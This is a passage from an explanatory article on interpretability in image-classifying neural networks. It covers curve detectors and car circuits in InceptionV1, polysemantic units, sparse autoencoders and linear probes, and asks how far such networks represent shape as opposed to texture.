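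The researchers argue that frequency is the wrong measure, because a barely active unit hardly affects later layers. They multiplied each activation by its frequency to get its contribution to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that total. The researchers attribute the rest mainly to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualized what had activated the unit, many images labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves.

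That visualization is weaker support than it seems. It draws whatever the active units in the previous layer respond to, weighted by their connections to 3b:379. Most of the strongly connected units are line and curve detectors, so the drawing could contain curved strokes for almost any image. The 55% figure is consistent with a curve detector that is often weakly active for other reasons, but it doesn't rule out a minor second role.

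### Synthetic curves and angles

Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves, because photographs aren't labelled with the angle and radius of every curve. They varied orientation and curvature across a grid and recorded each unit's activation for every drawing. The best drawings raised the activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that these units respond best to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but also respond to a wide range of other radii. Cammarata and colleagues also varied the curves' fill and colour, and report that colour and lighting make little difference.

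The curve detectors have a graded response to contours that bend in a particular way. They respond somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations, so the researchers used angles made of two straight lines to test whether any contour running in the right direction would activate them. The activation rose when either line ran along the tangent of the preferred curve, and rose most when the whole corner approximated the curve. Rounding the corner step by step raised it further. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) suggests that corners partly activate such units because a corner touches the matching arc at its end points.

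The grids also showed that some changes in angle or radius that people can barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations, so a smooth average response can hide erratic behaviour on particular images.

A radial tuning curve shows the ten units together. Direction from the centre represents the curve's orientation, and distance represents the unit's activation. Each unit forms a petal that points toward its preferred orientation. The petals are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps at the top of the plot and smaller ones at the bottom, whereas even spacing would place them 36° apart. Units that respond to two orientations, called double curve detectors, partly fill these gaps.

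The two layers before 3b also contain curve detectors, but these respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way as well. This second response disappears in 3b. Units in the next layer, 4a, are harder to describe. One seemed to respond to upward-facing curves and two other angles, until photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. Cammarata and colleagues concede that whether to call this unit a curve detector or an object detector is a judgement call.

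### Reading a curve from the weights

All these tests use only the unit's input and output. Olah and colleagues also examined the weights that connect the 3b units to curve detectors in the layer below. Each pair of units has a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position.

When both units have the same preferred orientation, the large positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. If the later unit detects an arch, the positive weights form an arch, and the unit's activation is high when short, similarly oriented pieces of curve appear at each point along it. The weights from earlier units with the opposite orientation are negative along the same path. The pattern rotates with the 3b unit's preferred orientation.

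Even a curve detector therefore depends on spatial arrangement, since scattering the same short pieces around the window would put many of them on zero or negative weights. The distance involved is small. Adjacent positions in this layer are 8 pixels apart, so the grid's outermost positions are 32 pixels apart in an image 224 pixels wide.

This reading simplifies the network. InceptionV1 computes the connection in two steps with a ReLU between them, but Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights together as if the ReLU weren't there. The reading also leaves out many smaller weights whose role they say they don't understand.

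This construction also occurs in other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, though they call their evidence for such similarities anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces curve detectors back to line detectors in a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture.

### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

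Someone who really understands the algorithm should be able to write it from scratch. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand instead of training it. Their network turns simple edge filters into lines and early curves, then combines these into full curve detectors. Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a short program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers. On synthetic curves, the handmade units respond much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

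Rohin Shah writes in the Alignment Newsletter that the circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Much of it consists of rotated copies of the same pattern, so a person has only about one-fiftieth as much to understand. Shah also notes that the rebuilt detectors, unlike the originals, aren't robust to colours and textures.

The reconstruction confirms how short oriented pieces combine into a curve, but it leaves out much of what lets the trained unit respond to the same curve on fur, metal or painted wood. That tolerance separates a shape detector from a detector for one kind of surface. The evidence for the tolerance comes from the photographs and drawings.

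### How much arrangement the car circuit encodes

Olah and colleagues also traced detectors for parts of objects. In layer 4c, they found a unit that responds to cars. The three units with the largest weights into it are in the layer below, 4b, and their pictures show windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights from the window unit are largest at the top of the convolutional filter, and those from the wheel unit are largest at the bottom.

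An invented version shows what such weights can distinguish. Let $V$ be the activation of a window detector and $W$ that of a wheel detector, each measured at the top and bottom of the window. The car unit computes

$$\max\big(0,\;2V_{\text{top}}-V_{\text{bottom}}+2W_{\text{bottom}}-W_{\text{top}}-3\big).$$

| Image | Nonzero inputs | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | $V_{\text{top}}=1$, $W_{\text{bottom}}=1$ | 1 | 1 |
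| Car upside down | $V_{\text{bottom}}=1$, $W_{\text{top}}=1$ | −5 | 0 |
| Car window, no wheels | $V_{\text{top}}=1$ | −1 | 0 |
| Very conspicuous windows, no wheels | $V_{\text{top}}=2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Car window above a bicycle wheel | $V_{\text{top}}=1$, $W_{\text{bottom}}=1$ | 1 | 1 |

This unit does more than count parts, because it distinguishes an upright car from the same car upside down. But it encodes only roughly which parts are above and which are below. A strong response to one part can make up for the absence of the other, and the unit has no information about the distance between the wheels or the line of the roof and bonnet. The trained unit has more inputs than this one and may be more discriminating. Testing that would require showing it images with the parts moved.

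In the same network, separate groups of units respond to left-facing and right-facing dog heads over several layers. Each group inhibits the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Some units that detect a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Olah and colleagues found this surprising because the network could have detected eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement.

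### Whether the circuit affects the answer

*Zoom In* supports the car circuit with pictures and weights, but doesn't report whether changing the circuit alters how the network classifies cars. According to Olah's slides on the dog-head circuit, removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. This is evidence that the unit affects the classification, and general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation because the errors depend on direction. The result doesn't show whether the arrangement of head and neck matters in itself, because removing the unit also removes its response to the head.

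Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, did test a car circuit. Their method scores the connection from unit $m$ to unit $n$ in the next layer by multiplying the size of $m$'s activation by the gradient of $n$'s response with respect to it:

$$|a_m|\cdot\frac{\partial\|a_n\|_2}{\partial a_m},$$

where $\|a_n\|_2$ measures the size of unit $n$'s response over all positions. They averaged the scores over 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and repeatedly selected the units with the highest totals. The result included all four units from *Zoom In* and several more that respond to cars.

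They then ran the network on sports cars but replaced the activations along the circuit with those from a picture of bananas. This changed the output probabilities more than doing the same to random units, to units with large weights, or to units chosen for their link to the car categories. The enlarged circuit therefore affects the network's output. The experiment doesn't show how much the original four units contribute, or whether it matters that the windows are above the wheels.

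A second experiment suggests that large weights are an unreliable guide to which units matter. A large weight has no effect if the unit behind it is inactive, or if later layers don't use the result. Rajaram and colleagues fine-tuned InceptionV1 on pictures that combined two items on a plain background, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas, with a label for each combination. Removing the units with the largest weights had a negligible effect on accuracy, as did removing random units, but removing the units chosen by their own method had a large effect. This doesn't directly refute the hand-traced car circuit, since Olah and colleagues also examined what each unit responds to.

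### Curvature tuning in AlexNet

Neuroscientists can't read the weights between neurons in a monkey's brain, so they show a neuron many simple shapes and fit a formula to its responses. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, applied this method to AlexNet. They used 51 closed shapes at up to eight rotations each, for a total of 362 white-on-black images. Earlier researchers had shown the same shapes to monkeys while recording from neurons in visual area V4.

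Their formula describes each point on a shape's boundary by its curvature $c$ and its angular position $\theta$ as seen from the shape's centre. A unit's tuning is the product of two bell curves:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right).$$

The means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ give the preferred curvature and position, and the standard deviations determine how far a point can depart from them. One unit in the second convolutional layer preferred sharp points at the upper left, with $\mu_c=1.0$ and $\mu_a=135°$. The formula's predictions correlated with the unit's actual responses at 0.78. For a well-fitted V4 neuron that prefers a sharp point on the left, the correlation was 0.76.

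Two controls suggest that training improves the fit and that the formula does not fit arbitrary responses. In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the top of the trained network's range. In the trained network, 99% of units had a correlation above 0.07, but when the researchers shuffled each unit's responses across the shapes, 99% fell below that value. The formula still fit V4 neurons somewhat better on average than units in any AlexNet layer, after a correction for noise in the recordings.

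Pospisil and colleagues also moved the shapes within the receptive field. In the second convolutional layer, a unit's relative responses to the different shapes changed quickly as the shapes moved, even where its overall response remained strong. In the fourth layer, the relative responses were more stable. A unit whose relative responses change after a small shift may be responding to a bright patch at a fixed place rather than to the form of a boundary.

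The fits above come from solid white shapes, so they can't by themselves show that a unit's tuning depends only on the boundary. The unit could also be responding partly to how much brightness falls on each side of an edge. An outline drawing keeps the curvature but removes the filled region, so a unit tuned only to the boundary should rank outlines in the same order as solid shapes. There is some reason to doubt that units would do this, since VGG-19, a related network, did much worse on traced outlines than on solid silhouettes. Curve detectors in an early layer might keep the same ranking even if later units don't.

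The formula describes both a contour and its position relative to the centre. Even so, a unit tuned to a point at the upper left responds to many shapes that have nothing else in common. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations* describes the same pattern in the original recordings from 109 V4 neurons. Most responded to a particular kind of boundary in one part of the shape, and a single type of global shape could not explain any neuron's responses. V4-like responses are therefore good evidence that a unit is tuned to part of an outline.

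### When one unit serves several features

Unlike the units described so far, many units don't have one main role. One in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and its synthetic images contain whiskers and shiny metal rather than anything the three have in common. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. If two polysemantic units with five roles each are connected, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

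The car circuit leads to this problem. In the layer after 4c, InceptionV1 spreads the response to cars over several units that mostly respond to dogs, instead of keeping it in a single car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it allows a layer to represent more features than it has units. Since dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place, later layers can usually distinguish them by the combination of active units.

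A researcher who studied only the images that most strongly activate one of these units would call it a dog detector and miss that it also helps recognise cars. Removing it could lower accuracy on both. A unit could similarly respond to both an outline and an unrelated texture, and whichever one the researcher tested first would seem to explain it.

Suppose a network has three units, A, B and C. An upward curve activates A and B equally, and a downward curve activates A and C equally. Unit A looks like a detector for both curves, and its activation alone doesn't show which one is present. The three activations together do, because (3, 3, 0) means an upward curve and (3, 0, 3) a downward one. Each curve feature is therefore a direction in the space of activations rather than a single unit.

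### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions automatically. It is a small network that takes the activations $x$ at one position in a layer and rebuilds them from a list of features:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)\ge 0$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant. The list is longer than the number of units, but training allows only a few features to be active at once. It does so by minimizing the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity:

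$$\Big\|x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

In the example, the sparsest way to rebuild (3, 3, 0) is to use a single feature with direction (1, 1, 0), so the autoencoder would tend to learn the upward curve as one feature.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers, using about 5 billion activation vectors for each. In layer 3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as the layer had units. Its features included close matches for the known curve detectors, as well as further curve detectors at orientations where the radial tuning curve had gaps. Tests with the synthetic curves of Cammarata and colleagues confirmed that both kinds respond to curves. The network had represented the missing orientations across units that nobody had recognised as curve detectors.

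The autoencoder also split a double curve detector, 3b:359, mainly into two single curve features and one double one. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder and raised $\lambda$. The double feature then shrank and the two single ones grew, which supports that suspicion. Another unit responded to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to separate this into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur, so the unit had mixed shape and texture, which confuses a test of either.

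Gorton presents these as examples rather than a systematic survey. InceptionV1 also processes each layer in parallel branches with different window sizes, and the main experiments in 3b covered only the 5 × 5 branch. Later tests found that even the features most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of their positive weights there, so the main experiments probably missed some features.

Researchers have since traced circuits in later layers using features instead of units, because polysemantic units had made this difficult. One chain of features in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) ends in a feature for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. Texture and parts are evidently processed through the same chain, and tracing it doesn't show which of them the network's classification depends on.

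### One block for every orientation

The orientation of a curve varies continuously, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each range of orientations its own feature. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group directions into blocks and require that only a few blocks are active at once. Within an active block, all the coordinates can vary freely. The length of the block's coordinate vector indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its direction indicates which version of the feature it is.

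For InceptionV1's curve activations, one block of 16 dimensions stayed active at every orientation. As the researchers rotated a synthetic curve through 360°, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They split the loop into Fourier components, which repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, 89% in total. The first distinguishes all directions, the second is the same for a curve and the same curve rotated by 180°, and the third repeats every 120°.

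We can see how a single curve detector could arise from this loop. Suppose that each component traces a perfect circle, and that a unit's weights match the block's activity for one preferred orientation. For a curve rotated by an angle $\delta$ from that orientation, the unit's input is proportional to

$$0.59\cos\delta+0.18\cos2\delta+0.12\cos3\delta.$$

This gives 0.89 at 0°, 0.33 at 45°, −0.18 at 90° and −0.53 at 180°. A ReLU removes the negative values and leaves one petal of the radial tuning curve. Rotating the weights gives the next petal.

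Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. The block is a neater description, and it explains why different methods can count different numbers of curve detectors in the same layer. It is less clear whether the network uses the loop as one feature, because later units still have their own weights for particular orientations at particular positions, and a compact description of activations doesn't show how those units use them. Fel and colleagues also predict that deeper layers contain blocks that combine a contour's curvature with its position on the object. Such a block would be much more relevant to global shape than one for orientation alone.

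### From a contour to an overall form

For the units in 3b, the tests on photographs, the drawings and the weights agree well enough to establish that they respond to local shape. This refutes the strong view that ImageNet-trained networks represent only texture. A network with these units could still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because later layers can use curves for many purposes. Cammarata and colleagues found that their curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve. One explanation they consider is that the network sometimes uses these units to detect fur, in which case units that respond to local shape would be part of a texture detector.

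To claim that InceptionV1 recognises cars by their global shape, a researcher would need to take several further steps:

1. Find a unit, direction or block that responds to the arrangement of contours or parts across the whole car, and show that it responds less when the same parts are intact but in different places.
2. Check that this difference remains when the car's colour, surface and background change, and when its position shifts.
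3. Change the arrangement signal inside the network while keeping the signals for the individual parts fixed, and measure the effect on the car score and on the final answer.
4. Repeat the measurement on ordinary photographs of cars, including ones that activate the unit only moderately.

The first step looks promising because the car unit's weights predict a weaker response when the wheels are above the windows. Rajaram and colleagues came closest to the third step, but they replaced the activations of whole units, which changed the evidence for wheels and windows and any information about their arrangement at the same time.

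## Decoding shape from a layer's activations

A layer can hold shape information that can't be read from any single unit. Researchers look for it by training a small classifier, called a probe, on all of the layer's activations at once. A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information, and probes can decode shape even from networks with random weights.

### Training a linear probe

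A typical experiment goes as follows:

1. Freeze a trained network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Choose a layer, run a set of images through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. Give each image a label for the property of interest, such as the category of its shape.
4. Train the probe to predict these labels from the activations for some of the images.
5. Measure its accuracy on the remaining images and compare this with the accuracy of guessing.

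A linear probe computes a score for each category $k$ as a weighted sum of all the activations $a_i$ in the layer:

$$s_k=b_k+\sum_i w_{ki}\,a_i.$$

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. ResNet-50's final classifier has the same form, so if a linear probe succeeds, one more layer of ordinary weights could extract the same information.

Hermann and colleagues probed an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 that they had trained on ImageNet with central crops. They showed both networks the 1,200 cue-conflict images and trained one probe to classify their shape and another to classify their texture. With 16 categories, chance accuracy is 6.25%.

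Hermann and colleagues tested the probes on held-out examples of the shapes and textures, and averaged the results over five such splits. Accuracy on the training images would have been uninformative, because the probes had far more adjustable weights than training images, and such a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 9,216 activations after pooling and ResNet-50's has 100,352, but the probes learned from only about 700 images.

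The train-test split may have made shape easier to decode than texture. The dataset has ten source photographs for each shape category but only three for each texture category, and about 40% of the images were held out. Reserving one shape source and one texture source per category, and holding out every image that used either, would produce that proportion. If the images were split this way, about three quarters of the held-out images had a shape source that the probe had already seen in other textures, whereas only about a sixth had a familiar texture source. The probe could then often classify shape by recognising a source it had already seen, such as a particular cat, instead of generalising to a new one.

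### Probe accuracy and the network's answers

Hermann and colleagues also measured how often each network's own answer matched the shape or the texture of these images.

| Network and layer | Cue | Probe accuracy | Network's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | Shape | 77.9% | 19.3% |
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | Texture | 65.6% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, before the final pooling | Shape | 66.2% | 15.7% |
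| ResNet-50, before the final pooling | Texture | 80.9% | 44.9% |

(The ResNet-50 in this table is a separate model from the centre-crop ResNet-50 in their main comparison of crops, which matched the shape in 16.3% of cases.)

In both networks, the probe identified the shape about four times as often as the network did. This refutes the claim that these networks do not represent shape at all, at least if "shape" includes contours and parts. It also supports Baker and colleagues' argument that a network may contain shape information without classifying by it.

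Shape is easier to decode than texture from AlexNet, while texture is easier to decode from ResNet-50. Any bias from the split would favour shape, so it may partly explain AlexNet's result but can't explain ResNet-50's.

Towards the output, shape became less decodable through AlexNet's fully connected layers, where texture became more decodable, and after ResNet-50's final average over positions. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information. In ResNet-50, some of the loss may simply reflect the probe's smaller input, since averaging reduces 100,352 activations to 2,048. But the network's classifier receives only those 2,048 averages, so the 66.2% measured before averaging overstates the shape information available to it.

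What these accuracies show also depends on what the labels mean. Kim and colleagues found that the shape cue in such images is largely local contour. But Hermann and colleagues used the same images to train BagNet-17, which classifies from patches of 17 × 17 pixels and ignores how they fit together. It learned shape less well than texture, so they infer that shape requires global features here. That inference seems too strong, because many contours longer than 17 pixels are still local. A probe could reach 77.9% by detecting ears, wheels and handles.

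The "texture" label is doubtful for a different reason. People told to name the texture of these images were right only 14.2% of the time, so the label may stand for something that the network detects and people don't. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) found a related mismatch in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* when they grouped photographs of textures using the style-transfer measure $G$ from 12 networks. The best grouping captured only about half of the information in human texture categories.

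### Why the network doesn't answer like the probe

The network's own classifier learned from photographs, where shape and texture mostly agree, so its training did little to make it separate the two cues. The shape probe had to learn to ignore texture because it was trained on cue-conflict images, where texture didn't predict the correct answer.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a layer has two activations that distinguish cats from elephants. Let $h$ be 1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's, and let $t$ be 1 for a cat's texture and −1 for an elephant's. The first activation is $3t$ and the second is $h$, so the layer represents both cues perfectly but texture more strongly. (Negative activations can't follow a ReLU, but adding a constant would fix that.)

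In photographs, $h$ and $t$ are always equal. A linear classifier that starts with zero weights and learns by gradient descent increases each weight in proportion to the size of its activation, here in the ratio 3 to 1. Its score for "cat" is therefore proportional to

$$3\cdot 3t+1\cdot h=9t+h.$$

For a cat with elephant skin, $t=-1$ and $h=1$, so the score is −8 and the answer is "elephant". If we train a shape probe on the same layer, using images in which every combination of shape and texture is equally common, $3t$ is unrelated to the correct answer. The probe's weight on texture therefore stays at zero, and it classifies every shape correctly.

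A result from Hermann and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a linear classifier on the last pooled convolutional layer of another AlexNet, using ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the cue-conflict images, the classifier matched the shape 18.2% of the time and the texture 36.5%. So a linear classifier on the same kind of layer can match the shape in 18% or 78% of cases, depending largely on its training images. The comparison is imperfect because this AlexNet had learned from random crops and its classifier had to choose among 1,000 categories.

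Distances between activations also suggest that texture is the stronger signal in ResNet-50. Hermann and colleagues classified each cue-conflict image by its five nearest neighbours in the penultimate layer of a slightly different version of the network, leaving out images made from the same sources. This method has no weights to train, so it can't learn to ignore a cue. The predicted class matched the image's texture in 60.5% of cases and its shape in 4.3%.

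However, only part of the difference between 77.9% and 19.3% can come from texture outweighing shape, because the texture probes also did about twice as well as the networks' own answers. Stylized images are unfamiliar to an ImageNet-trained network, and many of its answers match neither cue. A probe trained on such images has an advantage over the network's own answers, whichever property it decodes.

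### Decoding from untrained networks

Probes can decode shape from an untrained network, so accuracy above chance doesn't show that training taught a network to represent shape. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained linear probes on networks with random weights. They used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. The probes had 23 possible answers, so chance was 4.3%. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified the large letter and the small letters with over 60% accuracy each. For an untrained ResNet-50, both accuracies were around 25% before the final pooling.

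Shape can remain decodable in a network with random weights because those weights don't erase the image. Each unit computes an arbitrary weighted sum over a local patch of its input, and its activation still changes where a stroke begins or ends. AlexNet's last pooled maps have only 6 × 6 positions, but a map that shows roughly where the ink is could still distinguish a large L from a large O.

The right baseline for a trained network is therefore the same architecture with random weights, tested on the same images. Hermann and colleagues compared their ImageNet results only with the 6.25% expected from guessing. Subtracting the 60% from the 77.9% wouldn't be valid, because the images and the number of categories differ, but some of that 77.9% probably doesn't depend on training.

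Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify by one feature and probed them for all the features. Besides Navon figures, they used coloured objects on a plain background, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Training made the target feature more decodable than in the untrained network, unless decoding accuracy was already at ceiling. The other features became less decodable but stayed above chance. Shape could therefore still be fairly decodable in a network trained to classify textures, even though training had made it less so.

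### When two features predict the same answer

In photographs of animals, shape and texture usually both predict the category. To see what a network learns in that situation, Hermann and Lampinen made sets of images in which two features always went together. If every triangle was red and every square blue, for example, a network could use shape, colour or both. They trained AlexNet on such images, then trained the probes on images in which the features varied independently, so that the shape probe could not rely on colour.

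When shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, but shape was less decodable in some layers than in an untrained one. When shape and texture did, shape was much more decodable than texture, which fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, too, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture. Training can therefore make a feature harder to decode even when that feature predicts the label perfectly.

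Networks trained on these images relied more on shape than texture, whereas those trained on Kayyam's circles and squares did the opposite. The two cues were equally predictive in both experiments, so the different results show that convolution can't impose a fixed preference for texture. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks preferred the feature that was easier to decode before training. Colour was easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. In Kayyam's images, texture may have been easier to decode than shape.

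Hermann and Lampinen also varied how often a second feature agreed with the one that determined the label. This hardly affected how well the second feature could be decoded. It was generally no easier to decode than from an untrained network, and was slightly easier only when the two features agreed 90% of the time.

A more direct test of feature difficulty used a small network that received 32 binary numbers instead of images. Half of the input contained an easy feature, which a linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which depended on whether exactly one of two numbers was 1. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but even when the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time, the network relied mostly on the easy one.

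A probe could decode the easy feature fairly well even when that feature had no relation to the label, but it could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network used it. A nonlinear probe did little better. Decoding a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it if the feature is easy to extract, and may be stronger evidence if extracting it takes computation. An outline on a plain background is presumably easy to extract. The relation between several parts may be hard, and if so, decoding it from a late layer would be stronger evidence of use than decoding an outline there.

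### How powerful a probe should be

A more flexible probe can decode more. A large enough probe could identify objects from the raw pixels because it would itself be an image classifier, but this would not show that the pixels represent the categories in any useful sense. A very weak probe, however, can miss information that later layers could easily extract.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a disagreement over the remedy. Some researchers want the simplest possible probe, so that they can credit success to the layer. Others want the most powerful one, so that they don't underestimate what the layer holds. Spiridonov and colleagues tested the effect of probe size on a task that needs no labels. They tried to reconstruct the patch of input that a convolutional layer receives from the layer's output at that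 position. Their measure was $R^2$, the share of the variance in held-out patches that the reconstruction recovers:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}}.$$

They compared a linear decoder with larger ones that had an extra hidden layer, up to 16 times as wide as the output of the layer under study. They tested four layers in each of five ImageNet networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. They tested each layer with trained weights, random weights and weights optimized for reconstruction, for a total of 60 cases.

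Spiridonov and colleagues set two standards before running the experiment, and the decoders met neither. The first was that widening the decoders' hidden layer from 4 to 16 times the output size should change $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases, but only 63% passed. In layers that compress their input, wider decoders kept recovering more, so even the best $R^2$ was only a lower bound on what could be recovered.

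The second standard was that $R^2$ should stay below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases when the patches were shuffled, which left the decoder no real relation to learn. Only 58% of cases met that threshold. A high score from a large probe therefore needs a control with shuffled targets. For a probe that names shape categories, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and check that its held-out accuracy falls to chance.

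The choice of decoder affected the scores more than it affected the comparison between trained and random weights. Switching from the linear decoder to the widest one changed which weights scored higher in only 2 of the 20 layers. With linear decoders, ResNet-50's trained layers preserved almost exactly as much of their input on average as random ones (a difference of −0.003 in $R^2$), and AlexNet's trained layers preserved clearly less (−0.103). These scores measure how well a layer preserves its immediate input, not shape specifically, but they make it less surprising that so much can be decoded from untrained networks.

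### Recovering the silhouette

A probe that sorts shapes into 16 categories can choose the right one without information about the whole shape. For example, it might classify an image as a bird after detecting only a beak. Islam and colleagues therefore tested whether the full silhouette could be decoded. They froze a network and trained a small read-out to mark each pixel as object or background, using photographs with hand-labelled outlines. The read-out had either one or three convolutional layers with 3 × 3 windows.

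The read-out's score is its intersection over union, the measure of overlap that network dissection also uses, averaged over object and background and multiplied by 100. Even a read-out that marks every pixel as background scores above zero. If objects cover a quarter of all pixels, it gets 75 for background and 0 for object, so its mean is 37.5.

| ResNet-50 weights | One-layer read-out | Three-layer read-out |
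|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 70.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained together with the read-out | 80.2 | 82.2 |

The ImageNet-trained network learned only from category labels, but with the three-layer read-out it came within 2.4 points of a network trained specifically to find silhouettes. Islam and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet-trained network's weights contain almost all the shape information this task needs. With the one-layer read-out, however, the difference was 9.6 points.

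The random network is a fairer baseline. With a three-layer read-out, ImageNet training closes 90% of the gap between the random network and the one trained for the task ((79.8 − 58.0)/(82.2 − 58.0) = 0.90). With a one-layer read-out, it closes 70%. Three stacked 3 × 3 windows span 7 × 7 positions, so the three-layer read-out can combine information from a wide area and may compute some of the silhouette itself.

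Islam and colleagues also trained one-layer read-outs on each stage of ResNet-50, counting the opening convolution as the first. The silhouette score rose from 44.7 in the first stage to 70.8 in the fourth and was 70.6 in the fifth. Combining all five stages raised it to 77.3, so the early stages contain details of the outline that are hard to decode from the fifth.

For comparison, a second set of read-outs labeled every pixel with the object's category, such as "horse" or "person". Their score rose from 4.6 in the first stage to 33.9 in the fourth and 50.9 in the fifth. Between the fourth and fifth stages, the object's category becomes much easier to decode from ResNet-50's activations, while its silhouette becomes no easier to decode.

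Most of the improvement in the silhouette score comes early in training. After ten passes through ImageNet, the score was 77.1, or 97% of its final value of 79.4. The random network already scored 58.0, so the first ten passes account for about 89% of the improvement.

### Silhouettes without the original texture

These photographs still have their usual textures, which can help a read-out find the object. For example, a read-out can use the difference between fur and grass to locate a dog, even if the network doesn't encode the dog's outline. Islam and colleagues therefore also tested the networks on stylized photographs.

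| Training images | Silhouette, ordinary photos | Pixel categories, ordinary photos | Silhouette, stylized photos | Pixel categories, stylized photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

Islam and colleagues take the difference between the ImageNet-trained network's silhouette score of 45.7 and its category score of 8.5 as a sign that the network captures an object's shape without connecting that shape to the right category. But the two scores are on different scales, because the silhouette task has two possible labels and the category task has many more. The random network has no knowledge of categories, yet the difference between its scores on ordinary photographs was even larger, at 58.0 for silhouettes and 6.0 for categories. The ImageNet-trained network's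 silhouette score is also low enough that it may not have captured much of the outline.

Comparing networks on the same task is more informative. Training on stylized images raised the silhouette score on stylized photographs by 14.6 points and the category score by 17.9, so both kinds of information survived a change of texture much better. But the category score was still only 26.4, which means the network labelled most objects badly pixel by pixel, even though Geirhos and colleagues had measured a shape bias of 81% for this kind of training.

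On ordinary photographs, the network trained on stylized images had a slightly lower silhouette score than the standard one. So a network can classify by shape far more often without the object's silhouette being easier to decode from its activations. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the lower score, since ordinary photographs were new to the network trained on stylized images, just as stylized images were new to the standard network.

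The stylized test can't show that a layer lacks outline information. A read-out trained on ordinary photographs may rely on texture even if the layer also carries outline information, much as the photograph classifier does in the cat-and-elephant example. Training a new read-out on stylized photographs would help distinguish a layer that lacks outline information from a read-out that doesn't use it.

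*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares 25 vision transformers using linear probes trained on ordinary photographs to label each patch as object or background. For the most robust model, probe accuracy was 98.1% on new photographs and 98.6% after random textures or colours replaced the surfaces of object and background. For the weakest model, it fell from 95.8% to 85.8%. Models trained to recognise objects generally lost more accuracy than the others.

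Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, which makes high accuracy on this task less impressive. A baseline that used only a patch's position was right 79.8% of the time. The paper therefore also tests invented shapes that often avoid the centre, and the most robust model still reached 98.6% on them. It did much worse on images with two regions separated by a curve, where the probe trained on photographs chose the convex side for only 73.0% of patches. A probe trained directly on such images was right for 97.7%, so the layers did contain information about convexity, but the probe trained on photographs had learned to use only part of it.

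These transformers differ from ResNet-50 in architecture and often in training, so the results don't transfer to it. The paper also states that its method can't show how information about the object and background affects a model's other abilities.

### Linking the image, the layer and the decision

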